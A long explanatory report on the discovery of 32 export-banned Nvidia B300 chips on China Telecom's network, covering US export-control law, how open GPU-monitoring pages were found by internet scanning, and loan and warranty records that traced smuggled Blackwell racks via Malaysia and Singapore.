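# Banned Nvidia B300 chips in China Telecom's network, and the evidence on chip smuggling to China

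## The B300 chip, the US export ban and China Telecom

In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava said it had found 32 Nvidia B300 chips on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned telecommunications company, according to Liu in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*. Lava found them through monitoring systems linked to the network and could not tell where the machines physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. US export rules bar Nvidia from selling the B300 to China. Nvidia replied that chip smuggling is "a drop in the bucket" and a non-factor.

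Nvidia is an American company that designs most of the chips on which large AI models train and run. The US government began to restrict exports of the best ones to China in October 2022. The purpose, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI, both military and civilian. A second round of restrictions in October 2023 covered the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed as compliant alternatives for the Chinese market (Mills, *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, 2026). The H20, another chip for that market, needed a licence from April 2025 and was given a reprieve in July, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of the smuggling trade by the research group Epoch AI. In January 2026 the more powerful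 H200 became available to Chinese buyers on conditions, but the B300 did not.

### The chip and the machines it comes in

The B300 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation of data-centre GPUs, the B200 to its successor, Blackwell, and the B300 to an upgrade of Blackwell that Nvidia markets as Blackwell Ultra. The table gives approximate figures from Nvidia's specifications for the versions used in eight-GPU servers. The last row is a score that US regulators use, calculated from the rows above it.

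| | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 141 | 180 | up to 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 3,350 | 4,800 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 8-bit operations (trillion per second) | 1,980 | 1,980 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| 4-bit operations (trillion per second) | no native support | no native support | 9,000 | 13,500 |
| Total processing performance | 15,800 | 15,800 | 36,000 | 54,000 |

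Chips calculate faster when they use fewer bits per number, but the numbers are less precise. The B300 is no faster than the B200 at 8-bit arithmetic, but it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic and has more memory. These advantages matter most when a company runs a trained model for many users at once. Compared with the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China can legally buy, the B300 does 8-bit arithmetic more than twice as fast and has about twice the memory.

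Researchers who add up different chips usually convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI bases the conversion on speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which makes one B300 equal to roughly 2.3 H100s. Lava's 32 chips therefore equal about 73 H100s, enough to be useful to a research group or a small cloud service but far too few to train a leading model.

Few customers buy B300s individually. Nvidia supplies them on boards of eight to manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro, which build the boards into servers. A well-equipped ordinary data centre can house these servers, some of which are air-cooled. The other format is the GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack that joins 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 36 conventional processors. It weighs more than a tonne and draws well over 100 kilowatts, so it is harder to install and to move discreetly than the servers are. Thirty-two chips would fill four of the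 servers, or less than half of one rack.

The two formats make it easy to misread a count. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* also gives the figure 32, but for racks of the earlier GB200 type, which went to an Indonesian telecoms provider. At 72 chips each, those racks held about 2,300 GPUs, seventy times the number Lava reported.

### What the US rule forbids

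The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. It classifies advanced chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Since late 2023, data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have needed an export licence for China, as have some weaker chips with high performance relative to their area. All four chips in the table are far above the 4,800 threshold.

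The real difference between them is how officials treat an application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, provides for case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and if the exporter meets a list of conditions. All other applications face a presumption of denial, which means that officials start from a refusal. The operative text does not name Blackwell, but the B300 exceeds both limits, with about two and a half times the permitted TPP. "Ban" is a slight simplification, since a licensed B300 in China would be lawful, but no applicant could expect to get a licence.

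For the H200 the conditions are long. The exporter must certify that:

- the sale will not delay any order from a US customer or take factory capacity away from one;
- the computing power of the model sent to China and Macau will stay at or below half of what US customers have received;
- the chips are not for military or intelligence users, and no such user will reach them remotely;
- the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and secures the site, and has disclosed any remote users in China and seven other places, Russia and Iran among them;
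- an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States has tested each shipment there, if only by sample.

The concession covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments from third countries and transfers between holders inside China still face a presumption of denial, so a Chinese company that has lawfully bought H200s cannot freely resell them. Washington also takes 25% of sales made under the concession, as Loveless reports in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*.

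Officials may not be applying the conditions strictly. In a January press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, defended the policy as sale "under controlled conditions". In November The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Mills, citing a New York Times investigation, describes a licence granted to a firm whose Beijing office looked vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund. So a doubtful buyer can get an H200 under a valid licence. Such a sale may be bad policy, but it is not smuggling, and it would not explain how a B300 reached China.

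The licence requirement also applies to Chinese companies' operations outside China. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that it covers any entity that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, and guidance of 31 May from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences in such cases. A seller therefore needs a licence to deliver a B300 to a China Telecom subsidiary in Singapore or Frankfurt, just as it would to deliver one to Shanghai.

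The second is remote use, where the law changed a month after Lava's announcement. The bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent B300s in, say, Malaysia from a non-Chinese owner, generally without anyone breaking US export law. On 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted this. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 220 B300s by the figures in the table. Data centres already above that limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. A foreign data centre that rented out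 only 32 B300s (1.7 million TPP) to Chinese customers would still fall outside the new control.

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and the exporter reports the sale. The bureau said it included these countries because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". In October, a non-Chinese company in Singapore could generally buy B300s without a licence, and the seller's main duty was to find out whether the company was what it appeared to be. Tom's Hardware therefore overstated the controls for much of Southeast Asia when it wrote that month that such chips go only to "whitelisted" buyers who promise not to pass them on.

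### Whose law, and who breaks it

In headlines about the chips, "illegal" means illegal under American law, specifically the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act applies to the product itself. TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs in Taiwan, but they remain subject to US rules wherever they go because they derive from American technology. Anyone who ships a B300 to China without a licence breaks those rules, whether the shipment leaves from California or Kuala Lumpur.

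The duty to comply falls first on the exporter, which may be Nvidia but is often the server maker. The exporter must apply for a licence where one is required, and it may not sell goods it knows will go on to a prohibited buyer. Under the regulations, an exporter counts as knowing this if it is aware of a high probability or deliberately avoids finding out. A manufacturer deceived by a customer is therefore in a very different position from one that ignored the fact that the delivery address had no data centre.

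A reseller in Malaysia that lawfully bought servers needs its own licence to send them to Shenzhen, because the rules treat that shipment as a reexport. The rules apply even if the reseller has never dealt with anyone in the United States. Each wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

The same regulations forbid anyone to buy, store or use a controlled item knowing that a violation has occurred, so a Chinese operator that knowingly runs smuggled B300s is technically breaking US law too. But the operator and its staff are in China, beyond the reach of American prosecutors unless they travel, so enforcement concentrates on the middlemen. The Commerce Department can still cut the operator off from further American goods by placing it on the Entity List, the department's trade blacklist.

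Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, and no Chinese statute makes it an offence to breach American export rules. The trade is therefore fairly open. The OECD's *China Faces AI Chip Security Risks Amid Nvidia Export Controversy* (2025), an August entry in an incident database, describes Chinese firms that repair banned Nvidia chips and keep them in use. However, an importer who misdeclares servers or evades duty commits a customs offence in China, and the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Chinese customs officers had begun to check for Nvidia chips at major ports. A B300 in a Chinese data centre may therefore have been imported in breach of Chinese law, but possessing it is not in itself an offence there.

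The terms for this trade overlap, but the differences between them matter legally. *Smuggling*, as American officials and most reporters use it for AI chips, means bringing them into China without the licence that US law requires, whether or not the import breaks Chinese customs rules. *Diversion* is the movement of a controlled product to a buyer or country other than the declared one. It can happen within one country, for example when a server sold to a Singaporean firm ends up with a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore. *Transshipment* means sending goods through a third country on the way to their destination. Most transshipment is ordinary logistics, and it becomes part of a smuggling scheme only if the stopover is declared as the final destination. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, lists Southeast Asian transshipment and acquisitions by Chinese universities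 among the active pathways for restricted Nvidia chips.

Once in China, the chips enter a *grey market*, where dealers trade genuine goods outside the channels that the maker or the law allows. Epoch AI bases its estimates on the fact that someone must first divert a chip and then, in nearly all cases, resell it, so the same trade leaves evidence at both stages. Renting a GPU abroad involves no diversion or resale, because the chip never moves.

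### China Telecom, between two governments

China Telecom is one of China's three big state carriers. The central government owns all of its parent group, which holds a little under two-thirds of the operating company. The remaining shares trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai. The company has more than 400 million mobile customers and runs much of the fixed network that carries China's internet traffic.

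China Telecom is also one of China's largest cloud providers. Its Tianyi Cloud business, which rents out GPUs among other things, took in about 114 billion yuan (roughly $16 billion) in 2024. The company also develops its own AI models, and in 2024 its research institute announced that it had trained a very large one entirely on Chinese chips. Because China Telecom is both a cloud provider and a network operator, it is harder to tell who owns a chip found on its network. A server with a China Telecom address may belong to the company's own cloud, to a tenant in one of its data centres, or to a business that only buys its internet line from China Telecom.

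The Pentagon put China Telecom's parent group on a list of companies with ties to the Chinese military in 2020 and on a successor list in 2021. An order against American investment in such companies led the New York Stock Exchange to delist China Telecom in 2021. That October the Federal Communications Commission revoked the US subsidiary's right to offer telecoms services, and in 2022 it added the company's services to its list of national security risks.

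None of these measures deals with chips, and the case against a B300 sale does not depend on them, because China Telecom's headquarters in China is enough to bring the sale under the ban. They would matter more if China Telecom wanted H200s, because the exporter would have to certify that no military end user was involved. The Pentagon's listing would surely raise that question but would not settle it, because the Commerce Department applies its own definition of a military end user.

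Beijing has also restricted Nvidia chips. In the summer of 2025, according to the OECD entry, Chinese regulators opened an inquiry into whether the H20 contained back doors. After Washington allowed exports of the chip again, China restricted its import. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data-centre projects to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. As Reuters described it, the guidance applied to state-funded building projects, not to the whole state sector, and it may well not cover a private tenant's servers in a China Telecom building. Buying B300s for China Telecom's own new data centres, however, would be hard to reconcile with Beijing's policy as well as Washington's.

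The H200 has met the same resistance. According to Mills, again drawing on the New York Times, Beijing has withheld approval for large-scale imports, and around 600,000 units were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law the chips have already arrived. Chinese companies want them but still need Beijing's approval.

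## How a network scan found the 32 chips

*Tiltott Nvidia chipeket találtak Kínában* (2026), a short item on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, reports that Lava found the B300s using output from DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia monitoring tool, which anyone could read without a password. Liu describes the source less specifically, as "monitoring systems linked to the network of China Telecom". That description is consistent with the Hungarian report, but it could also fit other arrangements.

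### What DCGM Exporter publishes

A company that runs many GPUs needs to know which ones are overheating, idle or failing. This matters most in training, where the chips work in step and all of them wait for the slowest. Thoughtworks (2025), a technology consultancy, estimates that slow workers can cut throughput by more than 10% and waste up to 45% of allocated GPU hours. Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) collects readings from the GPUs in each server. The open-source DCGM Exporter converts them into a standard text format and puts them on a web page. Another program, usually the open-source Prometheus, fetches the page from every server at short intervals and stores the readings for the company's staff.

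The page travels over plain HTTP, the unencrypted form of the web's protocol, typically on port 9400. A port is a numbered channel at an internet address, which lets one machine offer several services at once. For each quantity it measures, the exporter writes one line per GPU. The line below is made up, purely to illustrate the format:

```
DCGM_FI_DEV_GPU_TEMP{gpu="3",UUID="GPU-1a2b3c4d-0000-1111-2222-333344445555",modelName="NVIDIA B300",Hostname="node-07"} 61
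```

| Part of the line | Meaning | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| `DCGM_FI_DEV_GPU_TEMP` | The quantity, here temperature in °C | The type of reading |
| `gpu="3"` | The GPU's number within the server, counting from 0 | How many GPUs the server has, from the highest number on the page |
| `UUID` | The GPU's unique identifier | Whether this is a GPU already seen elsewhere |
| `modelName` | The model | Whether US rules restrict the chip |
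| `Hostname` | The operator's name for the machine | Sometimes the owner, the site or the purpose |
| `61` | The reading itself | That the chip is switched on, and perhaps busy |

The sample output in NVIDIA's *DCGM-Exporter*, the tool's own documentation, has the same structure. Other lines on the page are more informative than temperature. Splunk's *NVIDIA GPU Metrics*, a guide for users of a commercial monitoring product, lists the metrics for load, power draw, used memory and free memory. Anyone who fetches the page repeatedly can see when the operator's chips are working and how hard.

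The most useful field for tracing a chip is the UUID, a 128-bit number that stays with the GPU when the owner reinstalls the software, moves the server or changes its internet address. But the UUID does not match any label on the hardware, so a customs officer could not read it from the packaging.

The exporter runs without a password unless the operator sets one. This is reasonable on a private network, where only the operator's own machines can reach the page. Nvidia's quick-start command runs the exporter in a container (a self-contained software package) and connects port 9400 of the container to port 9400 of the server. Docker, the program that runs the container, opens such a port on all the server's network connections by default, including public ones. If an engineer runs the command on a server with a public address and no firewall blocks the port, anyone on the internet can see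 the readings, and the engineer may not notice.

### From an open page to a China Telecom address

Finding such pages is routine work for a security firm. The internet's older and still dominant address system has about 4.3 billion addresses, and one computer with a fast connection can try one port on all the public ones in about an hour. The scanner then requests the metrics page from every address that answers and keeps the pages that contain DCGM's distinctive metric names. Researchers can also search the databases of companies such as Shodan and Censys, which scan the internet continuously. Both methods produce a list of internet addresses and the GPUs listed on each one's metrics page.

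Two kinds of public record link an IP address to a network. Regional registries, such as APNIC for Asia and the Pacific, record which organisation holds each block of addresses. Routing tables list, by number, the network that currently announces each block to the rest of the internet, which determines where traffic for that block goes. China Telecom's main domestic backbone is AS4134, and the company also runs networks with other numbers that have connection points abroad. If the registry and the routing tables both list China Telecom for an address, there is little doubt that the address is on its network.

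The chips' physical location is harder to establish. Commercial databases estimate where each IP address is from registry entries, routing and measured delays. They usually get the country right, but they can be badly wrong about the city and cannot identify a building. Tom's Hardware asked how the chips had "turned up in a Chinese data center", which is a likely location, but Lava's finding doesn't prove they are in one.

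### Lava's wider study

Lava had been looking at open exporters for months. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) describes four scans that Lava researcher Michael Katchinskiy and his team ran between March and May 2026. They found more than 2,000 servers with the exporter open to the internet, none of which required a login. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations and reported more than 12,000 different GPUs, which Lava valued at about $100 million.

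The United States hosted 5,274 of the GPUs, or 44%. Romania came second with 2,054 and China third with 1,967, which leaves about 2,700 for all other countries. The hardware included B300s, H200s and H100s, as well as RTX 5090 and 4090 cards, which Nvidia sells to consumers. Lava's valuation averages about $8,300 per GPU, far below the price of a B300, so cheaper cards must make up a large part of the total.

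The 32 chips were probably found in these four scans. Lava produced both the study and the China Telecom finding, apparently with the same tool, and the study had found B300s somewhere and nearly 2,000 GPUs in China. Markovic's article appeared on 9 October, two weeks before Tom's Hardware covered the China Telecom finding. But Lava could easily have scanned again over the summer. The passages Markovic quotes from Katchinskiy's own account of the study concern open servers and a software flaw, not export controls.

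If the scans are the same, the 32 chips make up 1.6% of the exposed GPUs in China and about 0.3% of those worldwide. The first percentage also assumes that Lava counted them under China, which depends on where its location database placed their addresses. The chips would also have been running by May 2026, less than a year after Nvidia's first customers received Blackwell Ultra systems.

The 1,967 GPUs in China may include some that were not smuggled, such as consumer cards, data-centre chips that arrived before the US restricted them, H20s made for the Chinese market and, since January, H200s with a valid licence. None of these explanations applies to a B300, so the 32 B300s are better evidence of smuggling than the other 1,900 or so GPUs together, provided that they really are B300s and are in China.

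Another of Lava's findings gives some reason to trust its technical reading. The team noticed during the study that about a quarter of the exposed servers also had debugging pages open. An attacker could crash the exporter by sending these pages enough simultaneous requests to exhaust its memory. The team first blamed careless operators, then reproduced the behaviour with Nvidia's unmodified official software. Nvidia accepted the report and published a security bulletin on 28 July. *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), the flaw's entry in a database kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 8.2 out of 10.

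In the same month, Lava published a separate scan of server controllers, the small built-in processors that let administrators start and repair a machine remotely. It found 36,872 of them open to the internet, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Server Management Interfaces Are Exposing Passwords To Anyone* (2026). Lava calculated that an eight-GPU server could recover a factory password on Supermicro hardware in about an hour, then confirmed this on two machines at a provider whose policy allowed such tests. On another server, it found a ransom demand on the login page but said it could not confirm that anyone had encrypted the data. Lava was similarly cautious about the B300s, acknowledging that it does not know where they are. However, its work described here mostly involved finding exposed machines, which is easier than working out who owns them.

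### Whether the readings are real

The exporter's page is ordinary text without a digital signature, so anyone with basic skills could set up a page listing 32 B300s or change the model name on a genuine one. Nvidia says its newer Fleet Intelligence service verifies GPUs cryptographically, but an outsider reading an open exporter page has no such check.

Forgery is possible but improbable, because a convincing fake would take some care. Used and free memory should add up to nearly 288 GB on a B300, compared with 141 GB on an H200. A B300 under full load can draw more than 1,000 watts, while an H200 draws at most 700. Temperature and power should rise and fall with the load, and the same UUIDs should reappear from one scan to the next. Lava could have checked all of this from the pages it collected. It is also hard to see who would gain by faking four servers on an obscure port and waiting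 for a security firm to find them.

A relay is a more serious possibility, because an honest engineer could set one up for convenience. Suppose a company in Shanghai rents four B300 servers in Malaysia and wants their readings on the same dashboard as those of its machines in China. An engineer forwards port 9400 from each Malaysian server to a computer in the Shanghai office, which has a China Telecom line. If the forwarded ports are open to the internet, a scan finds 32 B300s at a China Telecom address, although the chips are in Malaysia. A Prometheus server in Shanghai could produce a similar result, since it can republish readings it collects elsewhere. Liu's phrase "monitoring systems linked to the network" would cover either case.

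Because such rentals were generally lawful, a relay would turn an apparent case of smuggling into a legal cloud contract.

Response times can partly test whether a computer in Shanghai is forwarding the page from Malaysia. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request comes from a machine at most 1,000 kilometres away. A forwarding computer in Shanghai would accept a nearby tester's connection quickly, but would then need tens of milliseconds more to fetch the page from Malaysia. The test would miss a Prometheus server that answers from stored data, but such a server normally uses a different port and adds its own labels to each line. A researcher who saved the full responses could probably tell these arrangements apart.

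### Whose servers they are, and where

Relying on a server's address alone can lead to blaming the wrong company for the software on it, as Lava's study shows. The largest group of open servers in the study was on the network of Voltage Park, an American company that rents out GPUs. It included 71 hosts with DCGM Exporter and 672 with Node Exporter, a similar tool for a server's processors and disks. Voltage Park told Lava that its customers had installed all 71 DCGM exporters and most of the Node exporters.

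The same mistake is at least as easy to make with China Telecom. In July its chairman, Ke Ruiwen, said the company had built more than 900 data centres with a total power capacity of nearly 8 gigawatts and was the country's largest provider of data centres for AI, according to 钛媒体's *中国电信董事长柯瑞文：将适度超前建设算力基础设施* (2026), a Chinese technology news item. Four B300 servers draw about 60 kilowatts, less than one hundred-thousandth of that capacity. If a tenant had installed them in its own locked cabinet, China Telecom's management might well not know about them.

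Names in the metrics can identify a server's owner better than its address can. Aqua Security's *300000 Prometheus servers and exporters exposed to DoS attacks*, an earlier study of open monitoring pages, describes a server that its researchers linked to the carmaker Skoda. The metrics contained Skoda's subdomains and web paths, and Skoda's security team blocked access after Aqua reported the problem. DCGM Exporter can also expose host names and, on some systems, the names of the jobs running on each GPU. A host name that included the name of China Telecom's cloud business would be much stronger evidence against the company than the address is.

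But doubt about the owner is mainly a defence for China Telecom. It does much less to show that nobody smuggled the chips, because the US rules depend on where the chips are as well as on who holds them:

| Where the chips are | Who holds them | Position under US rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China, including Hong Kong | Anyone | Unlawful without a licence, which officials would almost certainly refuse |
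| Another country | A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China | Supply also required a licence |
| A country such as Singapore or Malaysia | A non-Chinese company, even if it rents them to Chinese customers | Generally lawful |

If the servers are in China, somebody has almost certainly broken US export law, whether the servers belong to China Telecom, a private start-up or a foreign tenant. The innocent explanations require the chips to be abroad, either behind a relay or on one of China Telecom's foreign connections.

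The chips seem more likely to be in China than outside it, if only because most of China Telecom's customers are there. The great majority of the company's addresses are in mainland China, so an address picked at random from its network would almost certainly be there. But an address that reported B300s is not a random pick, and B300s are far more common outside China. The chance that these chips are outside China is therefore higher than the address count alone would suggest.

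China Telecom does not appear to have replied to Lava in public. It came closest to stating a position on 4 December, when Ke told a conference in Guangzhou that China Telecom always trains Chinese models on Chinese chips. According to 凤凰网's *中国电信柯瑞文：坚持“国芯训国模”，将适度超前算力建设* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, he said that the company had trained its Xing-4.1 model on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The report also says that the company has six clusters, each with around 10,000 Chinese-made chips. Even if all of this is accurate, it concerns only the models that China Telecom trains itself, so a tenant's servers, or four machines that the company had bought for testing, would not contradict it.

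Chinese state media have been more dismissive. *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* (2026), a Global Times commentary of 18 November, set aside "unsubstantiated speculation" about American chips in Chinese AI and suggested looking at what Chinese companies actually install, using a China Telecom tender for an estimated 5,248 AI servers as its example. Although the tender is good evidence of where most of the company's money goes, it is poor evidence about the B300s, because four servers are less than 0.1% of that order and no state company would buy banned chips through a public tender.

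### Why the count cannot be scaled up

The 32 chips may be part of a much larger number, but the scan alone is not enough to estimate that number. It detects only servers that have a public address, run this particular tool and lack a firewall or password. The total would be 32 divided by the share of B300s in China that are in such servers, and nobody knows that share. If it were 1%, there would be 3,200 chips in the country, and if it were 0.1%, there would be 32,000.

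Lava found 5,274 Nvidia GPUs in the United States, well under 1% of the millions in the country's data centres. That share is a poor guide to other countries, because operators' habits differ and a handful of careless operators can move a country up Lava's ranking. Romania ranked above China, although it surely has far fewer AI chips.

Scans may also find smuggled chips more or less often than other chips. A company that knows its servers are contraband has good reason to hide them, and if it does, scans would miss most of them. However, grey-market buyers cannot always get help from the manufacturer, and a small firm that sets up its own machines may leave more ports open than a large cloud provider would.

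Statistically, the 32 chips are also closer to one observation than to 32, because the four servers that hold them are on one network and probably have one owner, who made one mistake. Even if the share of exposed servers were known exactly, a single observation would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true average of 0.03 to 5.6 groups of servers like this one, and the top of that range is about 200 times the bottom.

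None of this weakens the finding as evidence that some B300s have reached China, because one confirmed case would be enough to show that. Estimates of the size of the trade must be based on other data.

### From "on the network" to "smuggled"

The identifiers that Lava collected could resolve most of the doubt. Lava counted unique GPUs in its study, so it presumably recorded their UUIDs, and the 32 UUIDs from the B300s would be enough to begin a trace.

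Nvidia or the server manufacturer would first have to link each UUID to the serial number printed on the hardware. Factory tests and warranty files are the most likely records to list both numbers. The exporter can also publish serial numbers, but operators have to switch that option on. The serial number identifies a particular server, and the invoice for that server lists a buyer and a declared destination. Lava cannot trace the chips this way alone, because the records belong to Nvidia and its partners. The Commerce Department can demand those records and check its own files to confirm that no one obtained a licence.

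Investigators would then ask the buyer named on the invoice, say a cloud company in Malaysia, to show them the servers. If the company still has them, with the same 32 UUIDs, the China Telecom address was probably a relay and there is no smuggling case. If it cannot produce them, or produces servers with different UUIDs, someone has diverted the originals. The trace would still lead only to the first buyer. Several dealers may have handled the servers after that, so investigators would need bank records, shipping papers or witnesses to find the one who sent them to China.

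The open pages may not last, because an operator can close port 9400 in a minute, and both Nvidia's July bulletin and the October headlines gave operators a reason to do so. Shodan or Censys may still have older copies, which another researcher could use to check Lava's count, the dates and the network. The UUIDs will remain useful as long as the chips run. If one of the 32 chips reappears on another open page, in an error log that an engineer posts online or in a repair request, anyone with Lava's list can recognise it.

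## Company filings, loan papers and trade records

Lenders often record a machine's serial number, which a network scan rarely reveals. In November 2026 Shanghai Innovation Bank filed documents for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million, to Shanghai Shuoyao. The borrower had pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, and the filing included the rack's serial number. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, recounts how three Bloomberg reporters used that number to find the maker.

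### From a loan to a factory

The People's Bank of China, the central bank, runs an online registry of equipment and other movable goods that borrowers have pledged. If a borrower defaults, the lender that registered first generally has the first claim, so lenders register quickly. They also describe the goods precisely, which makes it harder for the borrower to pledge the same machine twice. Chinese law does not forbid owning a banned GPU, so a bank risks little in China by recording the serial number where outsiders can look it up.

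The trace went like this:

1. The filing tied the serial number to a borrower, a loan and a site, the Yangtze River Delta Project, which is a large data-centre complex in Shanghai.
2. The reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that assembles Nvidia chips into servers, had built the rack. Gigabyte would not tell them who first bought it.
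3. Bloomberg published on 27 November. Three days later Gigabyte said it had matched the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026), a Reuters report.
4. Gigabyte did not name the customer. It said that the rack did not belong in Shanghai and that it could not explain the journey.

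The rack's location is the least certain part of the evidence. The warranty database confirms that the rack exists and who made it, but a dishonest borrower could have copied the number from a rack somewhere else. Gigabyte's answer makes that less likely. The company's shares fell nearly 6% that morning, so it had good reason to dispute the story if it could, but it confirmed a sale to Malaysia, which smugglers often use as a stopover. By far the simplest explanation is that somebody moved the rack from Malaysia to Shanghai within about a year of the sale.

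Gigabyte also described the shipment as licensed, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) adds that the company called the rack a sample. The licence was probably Taiwanese, since US rules at the time generally did not require one for a non-Chinese buyer in Malaysia. Either way, a licence for Malaysia would not have covered the onward trip to China. Gigabyte believed it had since sent the same customer more equipment in small quantities.

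The size of the loan, $14 million, is harder to explain. Banks normally lend less than their security is worth, and a rack of this type cost very roughly $4 million outside China in 2025. The price in Shanghai may have been several times higher, the bank may have held other security, or it may have been counting on the rent the rack would earn. The loan is therefore a poor guide to what a smuggled rack costs.

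A second borrower at the same site, Shanghai Kezhan, has a parent company in Tokyo. When Kezhan borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025, it described a server with GB200 chips, an earlier Blackwell type, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). This is weaker evidence than the rack, because it rests on the borrower's description rather than a traced serial number. The lender was a leasing firm wholly owned by a local government agency in Shanghai, so a public body was apparently willing to finance hardware that Washington bans and Beijing discourages. Kezhan also listed 32 servers with H200 chips, or 256 chips at the usual eight per server. These servers have no known connection with Lava's 32 chips.

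### Megaspeed and the companies around it

Reporters were looking at the Shanghai site because of its links to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who founded Megaspeed in Singapore in 2023. She is not related to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed is a "neocloud", a company whose main business is renting out GPUs. Nvidia approved it within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

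US authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed helped Chinese customers obtain restricted Nvidia technology. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and several related companies, including its Malaysian subsidiaries, on its trade blacklist because of the risk that they would divert advanced chips. Such a listing is an administrative judgement about risk and does not require a criminal conviction. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

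US intelligence officials determined that Huang had given information to China's Ministry of State Security, according to *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Straits Times. The reporters could not reach her for comment. Even if true, the allegation is not evidence of where any server is.

"Linked to Alice Huang" covers connections of very different strength. ServerNews' *Китайскую любовницу Дженсена Хуанга связали с контрабандой чипов NVIDIA в КНР* (2026), a Russian account of an earlier Bloomberg report, lists several of them:

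- Huang founded Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing, which has servers at the site, about ten years ago. She formally passed her stake to her sister, Huang Yu, in 2017, and the sister remained majority owner until January 2026.
- Kang Wei, a long-standing business partner of Huang's, is president of the Yangtze River Delta Project.
- Megaspeed used an architect's image of the complex in a 2024 presentation to investors. The presentation described it as the company's largest AI site and left out the country.
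- Shanghai Shuoyao, the firm that later pledged the rack, advertised for engineers to work with H100s and H200s at an address half a kilometre from the complex.

The sister's shareholding is well established. The image and the job advertisements are suggestive, but a company can borrow a picture or hire near a landmark for many reasons. Shuoyao told Bloomberg that its ties to Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". None of these connections shows that Megaspeed shipped a server to China, and the best-documented batch at the site came through a different company.

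### Servers from a Singapore partner

The earlier Bloomberg report, published on 13 November, covers that batch. Companies in the Longteng group and Shanghai Longjie had pledged 193 servers at the Shanghai site as collateral for loans in January 2026. According to ServerNews, 22 were Dell servers with H800 chips, 52 were Supermicro servers with H100s or H200s, and 119 were Gigabyte servers whose contents the reporters could not identify. The declared value was 485 million yuan ($73 million), or about $380,000 per server, which is plausible for eight-GPU machines of that generation.

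Dell originally sold its 22 servers to Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore company that was then an official Nvidia cloud partner. Dell says it ended all sales and support to Aperia in February 2025 over concerns about diversion. Around that time, Singapore police arrested Aperia's chief executive on charges of defrauding server suppliers, which the executive denies. Prosecutors have since charged managers of Aperia companies over chip smuggling.

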